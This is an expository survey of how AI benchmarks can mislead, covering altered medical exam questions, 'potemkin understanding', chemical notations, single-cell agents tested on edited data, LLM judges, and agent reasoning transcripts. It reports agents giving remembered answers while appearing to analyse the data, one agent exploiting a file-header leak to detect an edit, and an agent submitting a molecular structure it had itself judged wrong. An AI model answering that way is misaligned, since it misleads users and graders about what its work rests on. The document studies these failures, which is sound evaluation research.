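The team also trained Llama 3 8B further on questions with such options, using the model's own responses. Its accuracy when "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. When "none" was wrong, its accuracy fell from 64% to 55%. The model had mostly become more likely to choose "none", which suggests that much of the original drop came from a tendency to avoid that option. Altered sets like the one Bedi and colleagues used have a related weakness, because "none" is the right answer to every altered question and a model that always chose it would score 100%. Mixing in questions where "none" is wrong would prevent this.

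The swap can also spoil a question by making another option defensible. Tam and colleagues give the example of an item asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but once that option is gone, "an embryo" looks reasonable. Similarly, when a medical question asks for the most appropriate next step, removing the best step makes the second-best step the best available answer. The clinician's check was therefore essential, and it excluded about a third of the altered questions.

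The drop was smallest in mathematics. A test-taker who has calculated an answer can see that it isn't on the list, but a question about business ethics often requires comparing the options. These altered items therefore work best when the test-taker can work out the answer before reading the options, as in the inflamed appendix example.

### How newer models do on the altered medical questions

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, repeated the swap on 100 MedQA questions with models that reason before answering.

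| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |

Drops of 2 to 10 points are much smaller than the 2025 drops of 9 to 38 points. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, which told the models that one option might mean the answer was not listed. The swaps were also made by a program, and if about a third of them were unsound, as in the earlier study, some answers marked wrong were defensible and the true gap could be even smaller. On 200 questions from MedMCQA, the set from Indian entrance exams, the same models failed to choose the new option 25–41% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because MedMCQA's questions are short, which leaves more room for a second defensible answer.

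The gap is wider when models have to answer without written reasoning. Du and colleagues tested 23 models this way on 2,382 medical questions altered to remove the right answer, and accuracy fell for 21 of the models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the best on the original questions, dropped from 82% to 66%. Relabelling or reordering the options, however, changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point on average across a wider set of medical tasks.

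Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options of several questions into one list and asked models to match each question to its answer. This should not lower the score of a model that can identify the right answers directly, but it will hurt one that relies on ruling out a few weak options. With extended reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 89% to 81% on GPQA. The team then deleted some of the right answers and allowed models to reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked an answer for 38% of the GPQA questions that no longer had one, and for 17% of such questions on a reading-comprehension test. Seven of the eight open-weight models (those anyone can download) did so for at least 87% of such questions on the reading-comprehension test. Printing "none of these" among the options reduced these errors for every model, but it also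 made ten of the eleven models more likely to reject questions that did have an answer.

Removing all the answer options is a harsher change. In *From Small to Large*, twelve models averaged 82.3% on medical questions with options and 50.9% without them, and the options made small models look closer to large ones than they were. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models fell from 76.9% to 57.0% on diagnosis when the options were removed. Doctors don't get a list of four possible answers when they see a patient, so the scores without options are probably a better measure of what they would need from a model. But doctors would also score lower without options, so these drops are poor evidence about how much models rely on recognising the right answer.

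By mid-2026, the gap that Bedi and colleagues found on MedQA had mostly closed for models that reason before they answer, but not for models that answer immediately. Testers would need to give clinician-checked questions to both doctors and models to find out how much of the remaining gap is real.

### Defining a concept and using it

The medical studies change a question's answer options. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a model on the same concept in two tasks, first defining it and then using it.

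They start with a formal account of why exams work for people. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and F_h is the set of those. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

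Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" when it passes a keystone set, a set of questions that would be enough to show a person understands a concept, but still lacks the concept. The name refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haiku thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 instead of 5-7-5. Correctly rejecting one 5-8-5 poem would then be enough to show that a person understands haiku. A model might reject that poem but accept a poem with four lines, which shows that it doesn't understand haiku.

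According to the argument, a human exam can be used on a model if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. It would also be enough for models to have only misunderstandings that people also have, since the exam was designed to catch those.

To see whether the condition holds, the team used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples were valid, write new examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

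| Task | Reported failure rate after a correct definition | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because classification is a yes-or-no task. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate so that 1 would mean performance no better than chance.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. But when asked to complete the third line of a short poem whose first line ended in "out", it answered "soft". It then correctly identified the two words as not rhyming.

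*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an online critique, objects that the doubling inflates the results. The doubled rates can mislead a casual reader, but doubling is a legitimate way to allow for guessing, and the original paper discloses it. The critique halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the classification rates had been doubled, so its corrected figures of about 20% for generating and editing are too low.

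Its other objections are more damaging. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone for people either. If it isn't, a model that defines a concept but misapplies it has failed in a way that people often do. Mancoridis and colleagues also had no human baseline. They reply that people who understood the concept wouldn't make the models' mistakes, and they give examples. But they chose those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples can't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

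They address the worry about keystones with a simulation. It required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten further questions. Adding examples to the keystone helped only modestly. But answering all ten questions correctly is a demanding standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do so for only 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰). The formal definition is just as strict, because a wrong answer to any question means that f is not f*. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general objection to such reasoning that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too.

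Some of the failures may also come from the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of psychological biases, but about 31% of its classifications were wrong. The classification questions asked whether the person who wrote a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the answer key was a majority vote of three psychologists. The model could therefore understand a bias and still give an answer that differs from the majority vote.

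The constraints on new examples are another source of error. One constraint for symmetric games requires every number in the two players' combined payoff table to be unique. Taken literally, this is impossible, because both players in a symmetric game receive the same payoff when they choose the same strategy. This flaw affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it can't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to produce a valid example for any of them.

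In a separate test that used no human labels, models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a new session. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 2%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that some models lacked a stable grasp of the concepts, and a hint that reasoning models had largely overcome the problem.

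The paper's last procedure gave a less favourable result. Models wrote and answered new questions related to MMLU questions they had got right. They then graded their own answers, along with copies in which they had inserted a subtle error. They misjudged about 31% of these on average, and o3-mini misjudged 33%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because either the answer or the grading must reflect a misunderstanding. But a model could also misjudge an answer because the error was very subtle, or because it had failed to insert a real one. That might explain why o3-mini did badly here despite being so consistent about its own examples.

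Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning the benchmark on 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the gap between defining and using these concepts has closed. The closest recent study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), asked models to spot altered definitions. Every model missed the same 69 altered definitions, most of which had a phrase removed. One definition of "conversational", for example, no longer specified that the interaction is between a user and a system. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such an omission hard to spot.

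### The same molecule in different notations

A chemistry question can identify a molecule in different ways without changing its subject. Chemists can refer to aspirin by its common name, by its systematic name under the rules of the international body IUPAC, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, or by CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. A question about what aspirin treats has the same answer whichever of these it uses.

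In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven open models about 896 approved drugs, using each notation in turn. The table shows the models' range of accuracy.

| Question | Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the drug used to treat? | 23–44% | 0–10% | 1–4% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 58–77% | 61–93% | 80–95% |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it have? | 6–42% | 9–70% | 21–66% |

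The models' apparent knowledge varied considerably with how the question identified the molecule. All seven did best on questions about a drug's use when given its common name, but they were better at identifying a benzene ring from SMILES than from the common name. Difficulty reading structural notation therefore doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

A model that doesn't recognise a SMILES string can't be expected to know what the drug treats, so Saadi and Wang looked at drugs that models could recognise. ChemDFM-v2.0, a model specialised in chemistry, correctly wrote the common names of 62 drugs from their SMILES. When asked about the uses of those drugs, it answered correctly for 25 when given the name but only 2 when given the SMILES. This failure is striking but rests on few molecules. An earlier ChemDFM model could name 72 drugs, and four other models named at most seven, so for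 most of the 896 drugs, failure to recognise the molecule would be enough to explain the missing answer.

Saadi and Wang also copied the internal state from a run in which the model was given the drug's name into a run in which it was given only the SMILES. This restored all of the lost probability of the correct answer in six of the seven models, and at least three-quarters of it in the seventh. States copied from a different drug made the correct answer less likely. These results show that the models had the knowledge but could not retrieve it when given only the structure. Such experiments come close to what Borsboom wants from validation research, since they examine the process that produces the answer.

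This change would affect people too. A pharmacist who knows what aspirin does may be unable to read SMILES notation. A chemist could draw the molecule, recognise it and recall its use, so the test is fairest as a measure of whether a model can combine those steps.

The seven models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters and belong to older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Nobody seems to have published the same paired test on the leading models of 2026, but other papers have tested one of the steps, translation between notations. According to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier models almost never produced a correct IUPAC name from SMILES, whereas o3-mini did so for about a third of molecules at its lowest reasoning setting and about 80% at higher ones. In *ChemInsight* (November 2026), models given common names produced the correct IUPAC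 name 45–79% of the time and the correct SMILES 29–57% of the time. Reasoning has clearly helped, but the gap between notations remains.

Adding a drug's common name to its SMILES is a simple remedy for someone using a model in a laboratory. When Saadi and Wang did this, models recovered 92–99% of the accuracy they had lost on questions about the drug's use. But the name has to be correct. When the SMILES was paired with another drug's name, models usually described the use of the named drug but the rings of the drug in the SMILES. If the wrong name belonged to a structurally similar drug, models detected the mismatch less than half the time, even when asked directly whether the name and the SMILES matched.

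## Single-cell biology: right answers reached without the data

Some newer benchmarks include experimental data for the model to analyse with each question. A tester can then change the data but keep the question the same, as with the concentrations in the ammonia problem. This is a more direct check of whether a model used the evidence than changing the answer options in an exam question.

### The task

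Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells by counting the RNA copies each cell has made of each gene. It produces a large table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, usually with notes on each cell's type and donor. Biologists call a gene a marker if it is active mainly in one type of cell. For example, PECAM1 is a marker of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels.

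Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, built the benchmark BAISBench from such tables. GPT-4o drafted its 193 multiple-choice questions on scientific discovery from the conclusions of 41 published studies, and a human expert reviewed and revised them. The AI agents tested are language models that can write code, run it and read the output. Each agent receives a study's table, a short background and the questions. The best agents scored about as well as five graduate-level bioinformaticians, who each answered a fifth of the questions.

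The answers are in the published papers, and some are also in textbooks. An agent could therefore answer correctly without analysing the table, although readers take a correct answer as a sign that it did.

Luo and colleagues ran two checks on whether agents relied on the data. In the first, agents had neither the data nor the instruction to answer from it, and they still scored well above chance. In the second, each question came with a table from an unrelated study, and agents scored much lower and often reported that they lacked information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the instruction makes agents rely on the data. However, an agent that opens a table of retina cells to answer a question about tendons can see that the table doesn't match the question, so the second check doesn't show what the agent would do with the right table. It could run an analysis and still give the answer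 it already knew.

### Editing the table

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) call an answer evidence-grounded if it changes when the evidence in the supplied data changes and otherwise stays the same. To test this, they made three edited versions of each question's data files.

- Evidence preserved. They shuffle the order of cells and genes and rename cells and donors, which should change nothing.
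- Evidence withdrawn. They delete the gene in question, remove a group of cells needed for the comparison, or make the candidate groups equal.
- Evidence reversed. They swap two genes' values, move a gene's activity to another cell type, or thin out one type of cell, so that the table supports a different option.

For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer a table supports, and they recalculated it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. Zhang and Li therefore ran all files, including the originals, through the same program, which also removed precomputed summaries that would have shown the original values.

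One question asks which marker, PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7, "was used to identify endothelial cells" in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the table supports the option with the largest difference. Zhang and Li ran the question 16 times on each version, three times with each of five models and once with Biomni, a biomedical agent.

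| Version | Edit | Option the table supports | Runs that chose PECAM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 |
| Preserved | Order and names changed | PECAM1 | 16 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 |
| Reversed | PECAM1 and PAX7 values swapped | PAX7 | 11 |

After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the table but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose PECAM1, but wrote in all three runs that the data could not answer the question. On the reversed table, only Haiku's three runs and two of GPT-5.6-Terra's switched to PAX7. BAISBench's answer key still lists PECAM1, so those five runs score zero and the 11 that stayed with PECAM1 get full marks.

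### Why one run is not enough

Two agents could both calculate the statistic on the original table, find that PECAM1 comes out highest and answer PECAM1. One would have reported whichever gene came out highest, while the other had settled on PECAM1 before opening the file and would have kept that answer whatever the result. Because their code, output and answers are identical, anyone who grades only this run must give them the same mark. A grader can tell them apart only by running them on different data.

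Zhang and Li say this is true of any run, but it holds only if the agent looked at the relevant data. If the agent never opened the file, the record of the run is enough to show that the agent's answer didn't come from the file.

Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), therefore combines three runs. Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data. Let c be the answer in the key and c′ the option that the reversed data support. Then

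EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ c or the agent flags W), and a(R) = c′ ],

where flagging W means stating that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. In words, a correct answer counts only if the agent also reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it is reversed. On the PECAM1 question only Haiku's three runs qualify, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%, although accuracy is 100%.

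The condition for withdrawn evidence can be too strict. An agent could measure the three remaining genes, find that none is a marker of endothelial cells and pick PECAM1 by elimination. It has used the data, and its conclusion is sound if one of the options must be right, but it gets no credit unless it also flags the missing gene.

### What the agents did

Zhang and Li tested AI systems on 18 BAISBench questions. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two GPT models ran in Codex. Biomni used Claude Sonnet 5. None of the systems had web access.

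| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | not tested | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data, only 12 points more than the 83% they averaged without it. Their average fell to 41% on EGA. Chance variation between runs explains very little of this drop, because the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time when they repeated a question on unchanged data.

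Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. Its high EGA doesn't show that it handled evidence most carefully, because some of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit flag that evidence was missing, every agent's EGA fell to between 17% and 28%.

The multiple-choice format explains much of how the agents behaved after the evidence was withdrawn. In 35% of those runs, the Claude agents said the data could not settle the question. They still had to choose an option, and in 84% of these cases they chose the one in the answer key. Zhang and Li then added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents chose it in 57% of runs without the evidence and never on the original data. Credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Benchmark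 designers could add such an option to every question with almost no effort.

The new option had less effect on the reversed tables, where the data do support an answer. The share of credit agents earned by keeping the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it can't analyse the table or because it answers from prior knowledge. To tell which, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced each gene's name with a meaningless code, both in the table and in the text. The numbers stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use prior knowledge of genes such as PECAM1.

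Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data, their accuracy hardly changed (94% before, 91% after), so the agents could do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence also rose for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 53% to 93%, and for GPT-5.6-Terra, from 53% to 87%.

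This is strong evidence that knowledge of the genes had kept the agents from following the table. The results on the full set of 18 questions fit this explanation less well. The Claude agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If prior knowledge were the only obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second. Some questions may have been harder to analyse.

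### Simulated data with nothing to remember

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) avoids the problem of remembered answers by simulating the data. The benchmark, built at OpenAI, has 129 problems in genetics and related fields. For each problem, the agent has to find errors in the data, choose a suitable statistical method and report one or more numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16.0%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

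Zhang and Li used the four of the ten public problems for which they knew exactly how an edit would change the right answer. One concerns how the strength of a loop in folded DNA differs between two groups of samples. The true difference is 2.40, and swapping the groups makes it −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. Its answer changed sign, as it should have, but was too far from the true value to pass on either version.

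Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as the edit required in 53% of runs. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the edits caused no extra inconsistency. Since the agents couldn't answer from memory, their main difficulty seems to have been estimating accurately. A low score on GeneBench-Pro or a high score on BAISBench therefore doesn't show whether an agent used the data.

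### Language models as judges

Some benchmarks have a language model grade the agent's work as well as its answer. Zhang and Li gave Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol the question, the original answer key and a shortened record of each run, without telling them the data had been edited. They calculated how often each judge rated a run that followed reversed evidence above one that didn't. A judge that always rated the first kind higher would score 1, and one that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.10, about the same as BAISBench's own marking (0.11).

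The judges' answer key was wrong for the edited data, so low scores were expected. But the records often showed that evidence was missing. In one case, Zhang and Li had removed the data for all cells from deeply decayed teeth. Agents in all three set-ups noted that these samples were absent, then relied on VCAM1's known function to name it as the gene that becomes more active in deep decay. The Opus judge gave each agent 7 out of 10.

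The judges were told that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. This instruction raised their scores to 0.83 and 0.73. The judge that had given 7 out of 10 for VCAM1 now gave 3. Zhang and Li did not check the judges' marks against human ones.

### When keeping the known answer is good judgement

A biologist who opened the reversed tendon table would probably suspect an error in the table. Suppose one file in 1,000 has two columns swapped, and the chance that PAX7 really is the endothelial marker in tendon is one in a million. A swap is then 1,000 times as likely as the alternative. It is also the correct explanation, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values. The question is which marker the researchers used, and editing the file doesn't change that.

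Some agents suspected that the edited data were wrong. For example, one edit moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, from rods to cones, the two types of light-detecting cell. Sonnet 5 wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods", saying that it was relying on known biology rather than the data. EGA counts this as a failure, just as it would if the agent had ignored the table.

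Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents distrusted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. They also note that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals in general (67% compared with 61%).

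The first point is the strongest, because a scientist who rejects a measurement should say so. However, the agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old one, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal. When they kept the old answer, they were usually open about the weak support, even if they didn't explain it.

The 67% is less persuasive because it averages seven very different questions. The Claude agents followed the reversal in 93% of runs on five of them and never on the other two. One of those two has a second defensible analysis, so the result there might not reflect any reluctance to follow the data. Agents therefore seem more willing to accept plausible reversals than implausible ones, as a sensible biologist would be.

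Two questions were about differences in gene activity between healthy and diseased samples. These differences are usually less well established than cell markers, so there is less reason to distrust a surprising result. Yet the Claude agents gave the answer the reversed data supported in only 17% of runs.

Hiding the gene names shows that the agents could read the table, but not whether they had good reasons for overruling it. Without the names, they had no basis for either recalling an answer or reasonably distrusting the data.

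Scientists also want agents to question data. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed GeneBench-Pro problems, told OpenAI that most agents failed when the data contained errors, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they "aren't cautious enough about data issues". Training models to follow every reversed table could make them even less cautious.

Trusting established knowledge too much can also cause errors. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals in 1982 when he observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry. Crystallographers considered such symmetry impossible, and many rejected his finding for years, but it was correct and later won him a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a language model would probably have dismissed the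 pattern. They did not test this, but the example shows why an agent should report when data conflict with established knowledge, even if it concludes that the data are wrong.

The best response to the reversed tendon table would be to say that the data point to PAX7, that this contradicts well-established biology and that someone should check the columns. A single letter from A to D can't express that, so EGA is a poor measure of scientific judgement on implausible tables, though it does show how rarely the supplied data determined the answer. The objection also doesn't affect the 83% score achieved without data. An agent can do very well on these questions without opening the table, so its score is weak evidence that it can analyse one.

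### Eighteen questions out of 193

These results may not hold for BAISBench as a whole. Zhang and Li found only 22 of its 193 questions that could be answered with a single statistic from the supplied table. The others may need several steps of analysis or knowledge from outside the table. They then dropped four of the 22 because the original data did not support the answer key. In one of these, the table lacked a gene that the question depended on. The four are benchmark errors like those that audits found in HLE and CritPt, and an agent that followed the data could have lost marks on them.

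The 18 remaining questions may be unusually easy to answer from memory, since six of them ask for marker genes. Without data, the Claude agents answered those six correctly 96% of the time and the other 12 about 76% of the time. They would therefore probably score lower without data on a set with a smaller share of marker-gene questions.

The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few questions. Sonnet 5 followed reversed evidence 52% of the time, with a 95% interval from 30% to 74%. Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, which limited how many questions they could cover. Their results are good evidence that a model can score highly while making little use of the data, but 41% is not an estimate for all 193 questions.

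In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) tried to stop models from answering their single-cell benchmark from memory. A language model proposed ten findings from each of 22 papers. Human reviewers tried to reproduce them by running code based on the papers' analyses, and kept 41 of the 220. The researchers then wrote questions about these findings and removed those that language models could answer from memory. Reproducing the findings ensures that the data support the answers, but removing the questions that current models can answer from memory works only until newer models learn the remaining answers.

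### How agents use evidence along the way

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied the steps agents take before they answer, using more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Four domains mostly require carrying out a known procedure: molecular simulation, building models of surfaces, predicting material properties with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and inferring the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

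The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple set-ups. To analyse the models' reasoning, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 transcripts. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, change of belief and commitment to an answer, then drew links between them, such as from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

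| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| It never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| It revised a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal. It proposed a structure whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that the structure must be wrong, then submitted it anyway, blaming errors in the simulation.

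That case is clear, but the 68% probably overstates how often agents ignored important evidence. A transcript counts if even one piece of evidence has no link to a later step. If each transcript contains 20 pieces of evidence and each piece has a 5% chance of going unused, 64% of transcripts will count (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model, had a higher rate (81%) than GPT-OSS-120B (35%), perhaps because it made more tool calls. The rate was highest in the procedural domains, where agents succeeded most often.

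The 68% figure may be too high because the labelling model may have missed some links. The model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would appear unused. It also read each transcript in short overlapping sections and could have missed links between distant steps. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of them, but agreeing that the existing links are correct doesn't show that none are missing.

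Likewise, an agent that never revises a hypothesis may have been right the first time. A better measure would be how often agents kept a hypothesis that the evidence had ruled out.

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what predicts success. Of the variation that their statistical analysis explained, a model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% and the choice of set-up for 1.5%. They conclude that better software around the model can't fix poor reasoning. That goes further than the evidence allows, because they compared only two basic set-ups. The software also cut earlier messages to 100 characters when a transcript grew too long, so an agent could have lost evidence before it could use it.

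All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on the leading models of late 2026. Li and Ho found a similar weakness in newer models on GeneBench-Pro, where agents often noticed a problem in the data and then continued with an analysis that ignored it. Li and Ho judged from the models' own accounts of their reasoning that stronger models had improved more at acting on such problems than at noticing them.

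## High-temperature superconductivity: questions on which experts disagree

Most of the tests described so far were written on the assumption that each question has a right answer, even if the answer key has it wrong. In an active field of science, many of the most important questions have no agreed answer yet. Experiments on different samples conflict, later work overturns early results, and experts who have read the same papers hold rival theories. Anyone who writes an answer key for such a question has to take a side, and a model then loses marks for giving the other side's answer.

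A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, but only at very low temperatures. In 1986 physicists discovered superconductivity at much higher temperatures in cuprates, which are ceramics with layers of copper and oxygen. The record for cuprates is now roughly −140 °C. Physicists have published thousands of studies of these materials but still disagree about what binds the electrons.

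### Twelve experts and 67 questions

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 12 specialists instead of an answer key. The panel recommended 15 review articles, and the team collected the papers those reviews cite, plus 28 newer experimental papers. A language model sorted the resulting 3,279 papers into theory and experiment, and the study used the 1,726 experimental ones.

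The panel then wrote 67 questions, which the team put to six systems in December 2024. Four could search the web: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two, NotebookLM (a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies) and a system the team built, answered from the 1,726 papers. The team's system could also show figures from the papers.

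Nine of the experts marked the answers without being told which system had written them. Each took a subset of the questions and gave 0 (bad), 1 (OK) or 2 (good) on four criteria:

- balance, meaning that the answer presents different views where the field disagrees;
- completeness, meaning that it leaves out no known experimental facts;
- concision;
- evidence, meaning that it relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them.

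NotebookLM had the highest average for balance, completeness and evidence. For each of the other systems, the table gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap from NotebookLM at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good.

| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Completeness | Concision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
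| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |

Sources disagree about how concise NotebookLM's answers were. Guo and colleagues say that it did slightly better than the web systems, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026) call it the least succinct of the six systems in Google's own account of the study, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*. NotebookLM's published answers are long, which fits Google's account better.

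Guo and colleagues conclude that systems restricted to curated papers generally did better than those that searched the web. This conclusion is well supported for NotebookLM but not for the custom system. Venugopalan and Kim rank the custom system second overall, but its marks for completeness did not differ significantly from those of any web system. Its marks for balance differed significantly from those of only two web systems, Perplexity and Claude.

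The custom system probably did worse than three of the web systems at supporting its answers with evidence. Every system was compared on the same questions by the same graders, so a smaller p-value generally means a larger gap. The custom system was much further behind NotebookLM (p = 0.0000002) than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini were, and it differed significantly from all three. Using vetted papers therefore doesn't guarantee well-supported answers. Guo and colleagues attribute the custom system's worse text answers, compared with NotebookLM's, to its simple method of finding relevant passages.

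The team also gave the two curated systems different instructions. It told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental results and write for a reader with a PhD in physics. It told the custom system to offer different points of view. Guo and colleagues describe no such instructions for the web systems, so NotebookLM may have scored highest for balance partly because the team asked it for balance. Giving every system the same instructions, with and without the curated papers, would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the papers.

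All six systems are now about two years old, and the experts do not appear to have marked any newer ones. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the questions and marking method are still usable.

### One question with ten lines of evidence

One of the questions is what evidence there is that cuprates have a quantum critical point. Chemists can change a cuprate's composition to add or remove electrons, which is called doping. A quantum critical point is a level of doping at which the material would change from one phase to another at absolute zero. Some physicists think cuprates have such a point and that fluctuations around it explain much of their strange behaviour.

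The panel expected a comprehensive answer to include ten lines of evidence:

- the effective mass of the electrons diverges, according to measurements of quantum oscillations;
- the specific heat has a peak at low temperature;
- the Hall number, which indicates the density of charge carriers, has a peak when extrapolated to absolute zero;
- the carrier density inferred from it changes from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping;
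- the material's responses depend on the ratio of frequency to temperature;
- the Fermi surface, the boundary between occupied and empty electron states, changes from separate arcs to a complete surface;
- X-ray diffraction shows how far various kinds of order extend through the material;
- ultrasound measurements show kinks;
- electrical resistance is proportional to temperature down to low temperatures;
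- a temperature difference produces an unusually large voltage at low temperature.

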